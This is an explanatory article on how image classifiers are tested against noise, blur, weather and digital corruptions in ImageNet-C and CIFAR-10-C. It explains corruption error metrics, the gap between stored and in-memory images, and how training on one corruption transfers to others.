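# Noise, blur, weather and digital image corruptions, and how robustness to one transfers to others

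## Image corruptions and how robustness to them is measured

An image corruption is a change to a picture, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, that lowers its quality but leaves its subject recognisable. It is not tailored to any particular program. Image classifiers, the neural networks that assign a photograph to a category, handle corruptions much worse than people do. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that is accurate on clean photographs but may mistake a bicycle for a motorbike when the picture is noisy or dark. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reported that modern classifiers of the time had an error of 22% on ordinary test photographs and 64% on corrupted copies of them.

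Those photographs come from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and a separate test set. Much of the research also uses CIFAR-10, which is smaller and takes less computation to work with. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories, and each image is only 32 by 32 pixels. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly, and its clean error is the share that it labels incorrectly.

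Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created the standard corrupted versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs for fifteen corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) and applied each one to ImageNet's test images at five strengths, called severities. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, has 75 corrupted copies of each image. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Where they could, they added random variation within a severity so that, for example, no two images have the same fog. They also saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

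Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities as running "from negligible to pulverizing", and images at the upper end may not meet the requirement that the subject stay recognisable. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering image models, leaves out severity 5 because the object is often no longer visible. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only severity 5, following earlier work on models that adjust themselves during testing. Two results on ImageNet-C may therefore come from images with quite different levels of corruption.

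In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, the preprint that preceded their 2019 paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) warned that results on 32 by 32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones. Much of the evidence on how corruptions interact comes from CIFAR-10-C, whose images are 32 by 32, so it may not apply to larger images.

### Average case and worst case

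Corruption robustness is an average. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image with correct label $y$, $D$ for the distribution of images and labels, and $C$ for a set of corruptions from which one, $c$, is drawn. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

To measure robustness to corruptions, researchers apply each corruption to images, record how often the classifier still gives the right label, and average over the corruptions. Ideally each corruption would count in proportion to how often it occurs in the world, but ImageNet-C gives them equal weight, even though frost on a lens is presumably rarer than JPEG compression. The average can also hide losses, since a model that improves on ten corruptions and gets worse on five may well score higher overall.

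Adversarial robustness is a worst case. An adversarial example is an image with a small change computed specifically to make a classifier err. Hendrycks and Dietterich write this kind of robustness as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the pixel values, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size and $b$ is a small budget that it may not exceed. (Read literally, the formula looks for one $\delta$ that does the most harm across all images. Attackers in practice usually compute a new one for each image.)

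Adversarial perturbations are designed to exploit the weaknesses of one model and must stay within a size limit, whereas corruptions such as fog target no model and can change every pixel by a large amount. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction, describing common corruptions as able to occur in any environment and independent of the model. A good score on one kind of robustness therefore does not guarantee a good score on the other, and experiments are needed to show whether the two are correlated.

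### Training on altered images

Data augmentation alters the training images but keeps their labels, so that the network learns to give the same answer despite the changes. Nearly everyone who trains image classifiers uses mild forms, such as mirroring and cropping. Two stronger forms are relevant below.

Gaussian data augmentation adds an independent random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, to every pixel. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) chose the noise's standard deviation at random at each training step, between zero and a maximum, so the training images ranged from nearly clean to very grainy. The maximum was 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

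Adversarial training replaces random noise with computed noise. In the common formulation, which *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) credits to Madry and colleagues, the aim is to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\hat{x}\in B_\varepsilon(x)} L\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}),y\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, $L$ for the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and $B_\varepsilon(x)$ for all images within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The inner step searches for the nearby image that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that image. The inner step generally can't be solved exactly, so researchers approximate it, typically with projected gradient descent, which makes many small moves that increase the loss and corrects the image after any move that takes it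 too far from the original. The number of moves matters. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) recounts that models from an earlier method with a cruder approximation remained vulnerable to attacks that took several steps. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the procedure multiplies training time by roughly ten, and they add that it substantially reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

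Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions, since a model trained on them will look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions, one for each group, for tuning. Researchers who study how corruptions interact deliberately break this rule, training a model on one corruption to see how it performs on the others.

### Corruption error

Raw error rates are hard to compare between corruptions, because some are simply more destructive. AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, has an average error over the five severities of 56.5% on brightness changes and 92.3% on impulse noise (scattered pixels of the wrong colour). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's error by AlexNet's. If $\bar{E}_f(c)$ is the error of model $f$ on corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities, the corruption error is

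$$\mathrm{CE}_f(c)=\frac{\bar{E}_f(c)}{\bar{E}_{\mathrm{AlexNet}}(c)},$$

usually multiplied by 100. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen values. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction.

This number mixes two things. A model may do well on foggy pictures because fog hardly affects it, or merely because it does well on all pictures. To separate them, Hendrycks and Dietterich also count only the error that the corruption adds:

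$$\text{Relative }\mathrm{CE}_f(c)=\frac{\bar{E}_f(c)-E_f(\text{clean})}{\bar{E}_{\mathrm{AlexNet}}(c)-E_{\mathrm{AlexNet}}(\text{clean})}.$$

The average over the fifteen corruptions is the relative mCE.

ResNet-50, a network widely used in this literature, is newer and much more accurate than AlexNet. Its clean error is 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 0.55. If that ratio held under every corruption, all of ResNet-50's corruption errors would be about 55. The table compares that figure with two of its actual corruption errors. The ResNet-50 error rates under corruption are approximate because they are calculated from the published ratios.

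| | Clean images | Brightness | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, error | 43.5% | 56.5% | 82.6% |
| ResNet-50, error | 23.9% | about 32% | about 73% |
| ResNet-50's error relative to AlexNet's (AlexNet = 100) | 55 | 57 | 89 |
| ResNet-50's added error relative to AlexNet's (AlexNet = 100) | n/a | 62 | 126 |

ResNet-50 keeps almost all of its accuracy advantage over AlexNet on brightness. It loses most of that advantage on glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, because its accuracy falls by about 49 percentage points and AlexNet's by about 39. Over all fifteen corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed between the two networks, and that ResNet-50's better mCE mostly reflected its better general accuracy.

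That conclusion calls for some caution, because AlexNet already gets 43.5% of clean images wrong and so can lose at most another 56.5 points, while ResNet-50 can lose 76. A weak model can look robust because it has less accuracy to lose. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) instead defines robustness as accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. By that measure, ResNet-50 keeps about 35% of its accuracy under glass blur and AlexNet about 31%, which reverses their order when robustness is measured by the drop in accuracy.

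Still, a network that is less accurate on clean images can be more robust by any of these measures. DenseNet-121, whose layers are more densely connected, makes slightly more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6%) but has a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8). *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) similarly found that, on tissue slides, ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images than its smaller relative ResNet-18 but not consistently more robust.

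Newer models have a lower mCE, but a gap between clean and corrupted performance remains. Yang and colleagues report an mCE of 66.5 for a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe, and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a more recent design with 84.0% clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-base's clean error is about 37% of AlexNet's, which is lower than its mCE, so it too loses part of its lead over AlexNet on corrupted images.

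### Different baselines

An mCE depends on the baseline error it is divided by, so scores that use different baselines can't be compared directly. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose AlexNet but said that any baseline would do, and other papers have made different choices. Hendrycks and colleagues divide by AlexNet's error on ImageNet-C but report undivided error on CIFAR-10-C. Yin and colleagues, on CIFAR-10-C, divide by the error of a normally trained copy of the same network. *From Code to Field* (2025), on diseases of mango leaves, uses ResNet-101 as the baseline. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, uses whichever model had the lowest accuracy on clean inputs.

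The choice of metric can decide whether a method appears to help. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 81%, but its mCE was 108, which is worse than the 100 that the model without adversarial training scores by definition.

This happens because each error is divided by the normally trained network's error. On shot noise, a grain that comes from the random arrival of light, error fell 15 points, from about 32% to 17%, which gives a ratio of 0.53. On brightness, error rose only 8 points, from about 5% to 13%, but the ratio is 2.6. The normally trained network had such low error on brightness that a modest loss there outweighs a large gain on noise. AlexNet has high error on every corruption, so with it as the baseline, small losses on easy corruptions would count for much less. Neither weighting is obviously correct. For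 studying how corruptions affect each other, it is sensible to look at the fifteen numbers separately and treat any average with suspicion.

### Fine detail, slow change and the question of transfer

The best-known explanation of these gains and losses relies on spatial frequency, which is how quickly a pattern varies across an image. Any image can be described as a sum of patterns with different spatial frequencies. A sky that brightens gradually from one side to the other has a low spatial frequency. Fur, gravel and the sharp edge of a leaf have high spatial frequencies because they change quickly from one pixel to the next. Looking at a photograph from far away removes much of the fine detail and leaves the slow variation.

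Corruptions differ in which spatial frequencies they disturb. Blur removes fine detail, while a loss of contrast mostly alters the broad pattern of light and dark. Yin and colleagues classify corruptions by comparison with ordinary photographs, which consist mainly of slow variation. They call a corruption high-frequency if its change to the image lies more in fine detail than a photograph's content does, and low-frequency if it lies more in slow variation. Gaussian noise therefore counts as high-frequency, even though it disturbs all frequencies equally.

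Transfer here means the change in robustness to one corruption, such as blur, fog or compression, that comes from training on another, such as noise. It can be positive, zero or negative, and there is a trade-off when a gain on some corruptions comes with a loss on others. Early results were mixed. Laugros and colleagues cite work by Vasiljevic and others in which training on blur from camera shake helped with out-of-focus blur, and vice versa. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that training on some blurs can fail to help with unseen ones. Yin and colleagues started from a finding that training on noise made networks better on noise and many blurs, but markedly worse on fog and low contrast.

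## The four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital

Fog and low contrast are the two corruptions on which noise training made networks worse. ImageNet-C puts fog in the weather group and contrast in the digital group, but the programs that produce them do nearly the same arithmetic. A few other corruptions are also very similar to one in another group. Hendrycks and Dietterich grouped the corruptions by judgement, describing what each one imitates but not testing whether the members of a group behave alike.

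Their published code defines what each corruption does at each severity. It scales each pixel's red, green and blue values to between 0 and 1. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy that accepts images of different sizes and has its own version of motion blur. Unless CIFAR-10 is mentioned, the strengths below are for ImageNet images, which are 224 pixels across.

### Noise

Gaussian noise imitates the grain of pictures taken in low light. The program adds an independent random number to every colour value and clips the result to the range 0 to 1. The standard deviation of the random numbers rises from 0.08 at severity 1 to 0.38 at severity 5. At 0.38, a mid-grey value has nearly a one-in-five chance of becoming 0 or 1.

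Shot noise occurs because light reaches a sensor as separate photons. To simulate it, the program multiplies a colour value $x$ by a constant $c$, draws a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean $cx$, and divides the count by $c$, which leaves black areas black. A fully bright value has an average count of $c$ simulated photons, which falls from 60 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5.

Impulse noise replaces colour values instead of adding to them. It sets between 3% and 27% of the values to 0 or 1. Because it treats the three colours separately, it produces scattered coloured dots. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that bit errors, which are faults in the digital data, can cause it.

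The extra noise corruption is speckle noise, in which the random number grows with the brightness of the pixel. Gaussian, shot and speckle noise differ mainly in how the standard deviation of the noise depends on the original value $x$:

$$\text{Gaussian: } \sigma \qquad \text{shot: } \sqrt{x/c} \qquad \text{speckle: } \sigma x$$

Speckle noise has its own $\sigma$ settings, from 0.15 to 0.6. For a mid-grey pixel at severity 3, the standard deviation is 0.18 for Gaussian noise, 0.20 for shot noise and 0.18 for speckle noise, so the three are hard to tell apart over much of an ordinary photograph.

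### Blur

Defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus lens. Each pixel becomes the average of a disc around it, and the disc's radius grows from 3 to 10 pixels. Motion blur imitates a fast-moving camera by averaging pixels along a line, at an angle chosen at random for each image.

Zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards its subject. The program simulates it by averaging the photograph with enlarged copies of itself. The largest copy is 10% bigger than the original at severity 1 and 30% bigger at severity 5. The centre stays fairly sharp while the edges smear outwards.

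Unlike the other three blurs, glass blur also scrambles pixels. The program blurs the image slightly, swaps pixels with randomly chosen neighbours (at most one pixel away at severity 1 and four at severity 5), and then blurs the image again. Much of the damage therefore comes from the scrambling. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 126 on glass blur, compared with 97 to 110 on the other three.

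Gaussian blur, the extra corruption in the blur group, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, with nearer pixels weighted more. It is similar to defocus blur, which weights all pixels in a disc about equally.

### Weather

Snow has the most elaborate program. It fills a layer with random noise, enlarges the grains into flakes, removes the fainter ones and streaks the rest with motion blur. It also whitens the photograph, then adds the flakes twice, the second time rotated 180 degrees. Snow therefore combines noise, blur and brightening.

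Frost simulates ice crystals on a lens or window. The program blends a random piece of a frost picture with the photograph. From severity 1 to severity 5, the photograph's weight falls from 1 to 0.6 and the frost's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.75.

For fog, the program generates a cloud pattern with the diamond-square algorithm, which starts from a coarse grid and repeatedly fills in the points between, each time adding a smaller random amount. If $p$ is the pattern (from 0 to 1), $m$ the brightest value in the photograph and $c$ the strength of the fog, the new value is

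$$x' = (x + c\,p)\,\frac{m}{m+c}.$$

The strength rises from 1.5 to 3 as severity increases. The clouds also become rougher, because the random amounts shrink more slowly from one step to the next.

Brightness stands for changes in daylight. The program adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to the brightness of each pixel, up to the maximum of 1, and never darkens a picture. At severity 5, every pixel that was above half brightness reaches the maximum, so those pixels no longer differ in brightness.

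The extra corruption, spatter, imitates liquid on the lens. The drops are pale turquoise water at severities 1 to 3 and brown mud at severities 4 and 5.

### Digital

The contrast program moves every colour value towards the average of that colour over the whole image. With $\mu$ for the average and $k$ for the share of the contrast that remains,

$$x' = \mu + k\,(x-\mu).$$

The contrast corruption keeps 0.4 of an image's original contrast at severity 1 and 0.05 at severity 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that contrast can be high or low depending on the lighting and the colour of the object, but their program only lowers it.

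Elastic transform stretches and squeezes parts of the image by moving pixels. It leaves their colours alone, apart from some smoothing when a pixel lands between grid points. Unusually, the main kind of distortion changes with severity. At severities 1 and 2 it mainly skews the whole picture, moving reference points by up to a tenth and a fifth of the image's width respectively. From severity 3 upwards, those points move by at most a fiftieth of the width, and the main effect is a fine local ripple.

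Pixelate shrinks the image and enlarges it again without smoothing, so it looks like an enlarged low-resolution picture. The small version has 60% of the original width at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5, where each four-by-four block of pixels has a single colour.

JPEG compression represents small blocks of the image as sums of broad and fine patterns and rounds the strengths of those patterns, usually rounding the fine ones more coarsely. The quality setting falls from 25 to 7, which is a severe range. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which earlier tested single distortions on ImageNet photographs, found no significant drop in accuracy between a quality of 100 and one of 20, so the researchers concentrated on 20 and below.

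The extra digital corruption, saturate, changes how vivid the colours are. Severities 1 and 2 remove most of the colour, whereas severities 3 to 5 exaggerate it, so a higher severity does not always mean more of the same damage. For saturate, spatter and elastic transform, an average over the five severities combines two rather different corruptions.

### Milder settings for small images

CIFAR-10-C has its own settings. The table gives the values for severities 1 to 5 in order.

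| Corruption | What the number means | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 |
| Defocus blur | radius of the disc in pixels | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
| Fog | strength of the cloud pattern | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 |
| Brightness | amount added | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 |
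| Contrast | share of contrast kept | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 |
| Pixelate | share of width kept | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 | 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |
| JPEG compression | quality | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 | 80, 65, 58, 50, 40 |

The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C falls between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C, and its strongest fog has the same weight as ImageNet-C's weakest. Milder settings make sense for small images, which have less detail to lose. The difference in defocus blur largely disappears when the radius is measured as a share of the image's width, but the differences in noise and fog remain. Severity 3 is therefore a different test on each dataset, which is another reason for caution when applying CIFAR-10-C results to larger photographs.

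### What the grouping rests on

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide their corruptions into four main categories but give no rule for assigning a corruption to one. They seem to group noise and blur corruptions by how the damage looks, whatever caused it, and weather and digital corruptions by where the damage comes from.

These criteria can conflict. Impulse noise would be digital if corruptions were grouped by source, since its stated cause is bit errors. Wang and colleagues' overview of benchmarks lists "bit error", a corruption from the later dataset ImageNet-3DCC, under digital but keeps impulse noise under noise. Brightness and contrast are a clearer case. Hendrycks and Dietterich say both depend on lighting, and the program for each applies one simple formula across the image, but brightness is grouped under weather and contrast under digital. Wang and colleagues list brightness under digital,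 without comment.

The similarity between fog and contrast is easiest to see with both formulas in the same form. Suppose that the brightest value in the photograph is 1, and write $k$ for $1/(1+c)$. Then

$$\text{fog: } x' = kx + (1-k)\,p \qquad\qquad \text{contrast: } x' = kx + (1-k)\,\mu.$$

The fog and contrast programs both fade the photograph and mix in something else, an uneven cloud for fog and a flat average colour for contrast. At severity 1, both keep 40% of the photograph's contrast ($k = 0.4$). At severity 5, fog keeps 25% and the contrast corruption keeps 5%. A network that performs poorly on faded pictures should perform poorly on both.

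Pixelate similarly resembles blur. It replaces each square of pixels with their average, much as defocus blur averages over a disc, and both remove fine detail. Unlike blur, pixelate also adds sharp edges between its blocks. Elastic transform has little in common with the other digital corruptions. It may be closest to glass blur, which also moves pixels short distances, but at random rather than in a smooth ripple.

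AlexNet's error rates, averaged over the five severities, give a rough idea of how uniform the groups are. They measure how destructive each corruption is, but do not directly measure transfer.

| Group | AlexNet's error on each corruption | Range in points |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6%, shot 89.4%, impulse 92.3% | 3.7 |
| Blur | defocus 82.0%, glass 82.6%, motion 78.6%, zoom 79.8% | 4.0 |
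| Weather | snow 86.7%, frost 82.7%, fog 81.9%, brightness 56.5% | 30.2 |
| Digital | contrast 85.3%, elastic 64.6%, pixelate 71.8%, JPEG 60.7% | 24.6 |

The noise and blur groups are fairly uniform, unlike weather and digital. Contrast is much closer to fog than to any other digital corruption. A comparison of AlexNet and ResNet-50 also suggests that the digital group is mixed. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 62 on brightness, 79 on fog and 89 on contrast, where a value below 100 means that it loses less accuracy than AlexNet. On the other three digital corruptions, it is between 111 and 146. The comparison covers only two networks, and all these numbers depend on severity settings that Hendrycks and Dietterich could have chosen differently. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a gain on one digital corruption will extend to the others. Later researchers clustered corruptions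 by measuring which ones networks improve on together.

The grouping also matters for the mCE. The mCE weights all corruptions equally, so a method that deals with independent pixel noise gets credit at least twice, for Gaussian and for shot noise. A better score may therefore not indicate the general gain in robustness that Hendrycks and Dietterich expected, given how numerous and diverse the corruptions are.

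### Stored images and images corrupted in memory

The released ImageNet-C files are saved with light JPEG compression, so every picture has at least two corruptions, and the pictures in the JPEG category have been compressed twice. Researchers can avoid this by corrupting images in memory, running the corruption programs during the test and passing the output straight to the network. The two procedures can give very different results.

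*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared images corrupted in memory with the released files on Inception v3, another ImageNet network. The researchers trained one copy of the network normally and one with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.4. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained copy correctly labelled 57% of the in-memory images but only 10% of the released ones, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions. The table shows accuracy averaged over all five severities.

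| | Normal training, in memory | Noise training, in memory | Normal training, stored files | Noise training, stored files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% | 34.3% | 38.8% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% | 31.1% | 32.9% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% | 19.3% | 29.8% |

When the corruptions are applied in memory, training on noise adds 27 points on Gaussian noise and 13 on glass blur. On the stored files, it adds fewer than 4 points on Gaussian noise and more than 10 on glass blur. Someone who tested only on the stored files might conclude that noise training helps more with glass blur than with Gaussian noise.

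The researchers attribute the drop to compression artefacts. Compression alone seems unlikely to be the cause, given the 2016 finding that moderate JPEG compression barely affects accuracy on otherwise clean photographs. The drop probably comes from the combination of compression and noise. The noise-trained network has learned to ignore errors that are independent from one pixel to the next, but JPEG rounds whole blocks at a time, which makes the errors of neighbouring pixels depend on each other.

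On their project page, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer the stored files, so that everyone tests on the same images. That is a good reason when ranking models. For studying transfer, in-memory results are easier to interpret, because each image contains only the corruption it is labeled with. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) counts the stored and in-memory versions as separate corruptions, for a total of 38. CIFAR-10-C's stored files do not have this extra corruption, because Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute them as arrays of raw pixel values.

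TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, offers a version of ImageNet-C regenerated with fixed random numbers, and its version notes record corrections to the file encoding and to the order of cropping and resizing. *Tiny ImageNet-C (Fixed)* (2023) replaced the faulty frost pictures in *Tiny ImageNet-C*, a version with 200 categories and images 64 pixels across, so frost results from before and after that correction may not be comparable.

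### Fifteen corruptions, nineteen or fewer

The four extras bring the total to nineteen corruptions, but papers differ in how many they use. Wang and colleagues count nineteen in CIFAR-10-C and fifteen in ImageNet-C. *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a Python package on PyPI, numbers all nineteen in a single list so that users can easily loop over them, and marks the last four as validation functions. *SwordBench* starts from nineteen but runs its detailed experiments only on Gaussian and shot noise, because those two lowered accuracy consistently across the models it tested. The in-memory comparison on Inception v3 leaves out motion blur, snow and frost because the researchers could not install some of the required software.

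Adding the four extra corruptions makes little difference to a plain average. AlexNet's mean error is 78.9% on the fifteen and 78.1% on the nineteen. Choosing corruptions mostly from one group matters far more, because a method that helps only with noise will score well on a test made up of noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich advise readers of their leaderboard to check each paper's results on all fifteen corruptions, because some methods improve performance on certain corruptions and reduce it on others.

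### Why studies of transfer break the training rule

In their 2018 preprint, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that researchers should not train networks on any of the benchmark's 75 combinations of corruption and severity. In the 2019 paper, they only discourage the practice and ask researchers to state clearly whether they have done it. They permit ordinary cropping and mirroring, and distortions outside the benchmark, such as uniform noise, in which every random number within a range is equally likely.

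The purpose is to measure how well a model performs on corruptions that were absent from its training. People handle unfamiliar corruptions well, and Hendrycks and Dietterich give the example of new Instagram filters. They also cite work by Geirhos and others in which robustness gained by training on specific corruptions did not transfer to different ones.

Hendrycks and Dietterich tried the permitted kind of noise by training a ResNet-50 for five more epochs (passes through the training data) to give the same answer for a clean image and a copy with uniform noise. The mCE got worse at every setting, and robustness did not improve even on the benchmark's noise corruptions. But if their pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as in the corruption code, their strongest noise was weaker than ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of training on stronger noise.

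Gaussian data augmentation clearly breaks the rule. The noise that Yin and colleagues added during training covers the benchmark's range of Gaussian noise almost exactly on both datasets. A good score on Gaussian noise after such training shows only that the network learned to handle the noise it was trained on.

Researchers studying transfer need to know which corruption a network was trained on and how strong it was. The benchmark supplies corruptions with known settings for both training and testing. The 2018 rule allowed training on the four extra corruptions, but this does not guarantee that the test corruptions will be unfamiliar to the network, because speckle noise closely resembles shot noise and Gaussian blur closely resembles defocus blur.

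The rule keeps the average meaningful, so a study that breaks it should report the corruption used in training separately. The comparison on Inception v3 does this by leaving Gaussian noise out of its overall score. On the remaining eleven corruptions that the researchers could run in memory, noise training raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6%, a gain of 7.6 points. But those eleven include shot and impulse noise, and without them the gain is only 3.0 points.

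## Which corruptions gain together when a model is trained on one

The comparison on Inception v3 followed one kind of training, Gaussian noise, across the other corruptions. Repeating the exercise for every corruption produces a transfer matrix. Researchers train one network on each corruption, test every network on every corruption, and compare the results with those of a standard network, which trained only on clean images. If $R^{\,i}_{j}$ is the robustness to corruption $j$ of the network trained on corruption $i$, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

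$$T_{ij} = R^{\,i}_{j} - R^{\,\text{standard}}_{j}.$$

Training a separate network on each of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions and testing each network on all fifteen gives a table of 225 entries. The fifteen on the diagonal measure how much each network gains on the corruption it trained on, which is usually a lot. The other 210 measure transfer to the other corruptions, which can be positive or negative.

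Robustness can transfer more strongly from one corruption to another than in the reverse direction. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) trained two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, on degraded photographs from 16 categories. Training on blur improved tolerance of both blur and noise, while training on noise helped greatly with noise but only modestly with blur.

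### The overlapping score

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici combine the two entries for a pair of corruptions into one number, the overlapping score. Their robustness ratio $R$ is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. For corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train three copies of a network: a standard one, one with $c_1$ added to its training images ($m_1$) and one with $c_2$ added ($m_2$). A simple measure of overlap would be the sum of the two gains on the corruption that each network did not train on:

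$$\left(R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}\right)+\left(R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}\right).$$

This sum is hard to interpret, because some corruptions leave much more room for improvement than others. A gain of 0.2 is excellent if a network trained on the corruption itself gains 0.21, and mediocre if that network gains 0.6. Laugros and colleagues therefore divide each gain by the gain of the network that trained on the test corruption, and average the two fractions:

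$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}.$$

If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same corruption, both fractions equal 1 and so does the score. If neither kind of training helps with the other corruption, the score is 0.

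Here is an example with invented robustness ratios.

| | Standard network | Trained on $c_1$ | Trained on $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to $c_1$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Robustness to $c_2$ | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Training on $c_1$ raises robustness to $c_2$ by 0.20, and training on $c_2$ itself raises it by 0.25, so the first fraction is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. Training on $c_2$ raises robustness to $c_1$ by 0.20, and training on $c_1$ itself raises it by 0.40, so the second fraction is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. The score is the average of the two fractions, (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65.

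Cutting the score off at zero hides negative transfer. Suppose training on $c_1$ had lowered robustness to $c_2$ from 0.60 to 0.50, and training on $c_2$ had lowered robustness to $c_1$ from 0.50 to 0.40. The fractions would be −0.4 and −0.25, and their average −0.325, but the score would be 0, the same as if training on either corruption had no effect on robustness to the other.

The score can be positive even when training on one corruption lowers robustness to the other, because the fractions are averaged before the cut-off is applied. If training on $c_1$ still raised robustness to $c_2$ to 0.80 but training on $c_2$ lowered robustness to $c_1$ to 0.40, the fractions would be 0.8 and −0.25. The score would be about 0.28, which looks like a modest gain for both. Laugros and colleagues devised the overlapping score to find redundant corruptions in a benchmark, and it is useful for that,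 but finding trade-offs requires the full matrix.

The score is also unstable when training on a corruption barely improves robustness to that corruption, because the denominator is then close to zero. Small random differences between training runs can then change the score a lot.

Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions on ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth ImageNet category. They trained each network for 40 epochs and corrupted half of the images in every training batch. This took thirty networks and two weeks on one graphics card. The two architectures they tested, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, produced very similar scores, so they suggest that the score does not depend on the architecture. Both are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, so the agreement may not extend to other designs.

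### Noise

ImageNet-C's three noises overlap strongly. According to Laugros and colleagues, the scores imply that a network robust to one of them will be robust to the others. The Inception v3 results are consistent with this, at least for two of the three. On images corrupted in memory, training on Gaussian noise helped about as much with shot noise as with Gaussian noise.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) had earlier found nearly the opposite. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, they trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, so guessing would give an accuracy of 6.25%. Two of the distortions look much alike to people: uniform noise, which adds a random amount within fixed bounds to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. A network trained on either one did well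 on that noise (better than people, in the case of uniform noise), but its accuracy on the other was close to chance.

Training on more kinds of distortion hardly helped with unseen noise. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on every distortion in the set except one of the two noises. These networks reached high accuracy on the eight distortions they had seen but only 11% to 14% on the noise left out, compared with above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

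Laugros and colleagues do not discuss this result, so any explanation has to come from comparing the experiments. One difference is the type of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves some pixels untouched, so a network could learn to ignore the black and white ones and rely on the rest. That would not help against uniform noise, which changes nearly every pixel. In ImageNet-C, Gaussian and shot noise are almost the same over much of a photograph. But the high overlaps also include impulse noise, which closely resembles salt-and-pepper noise, so this can't be the whole explanation.

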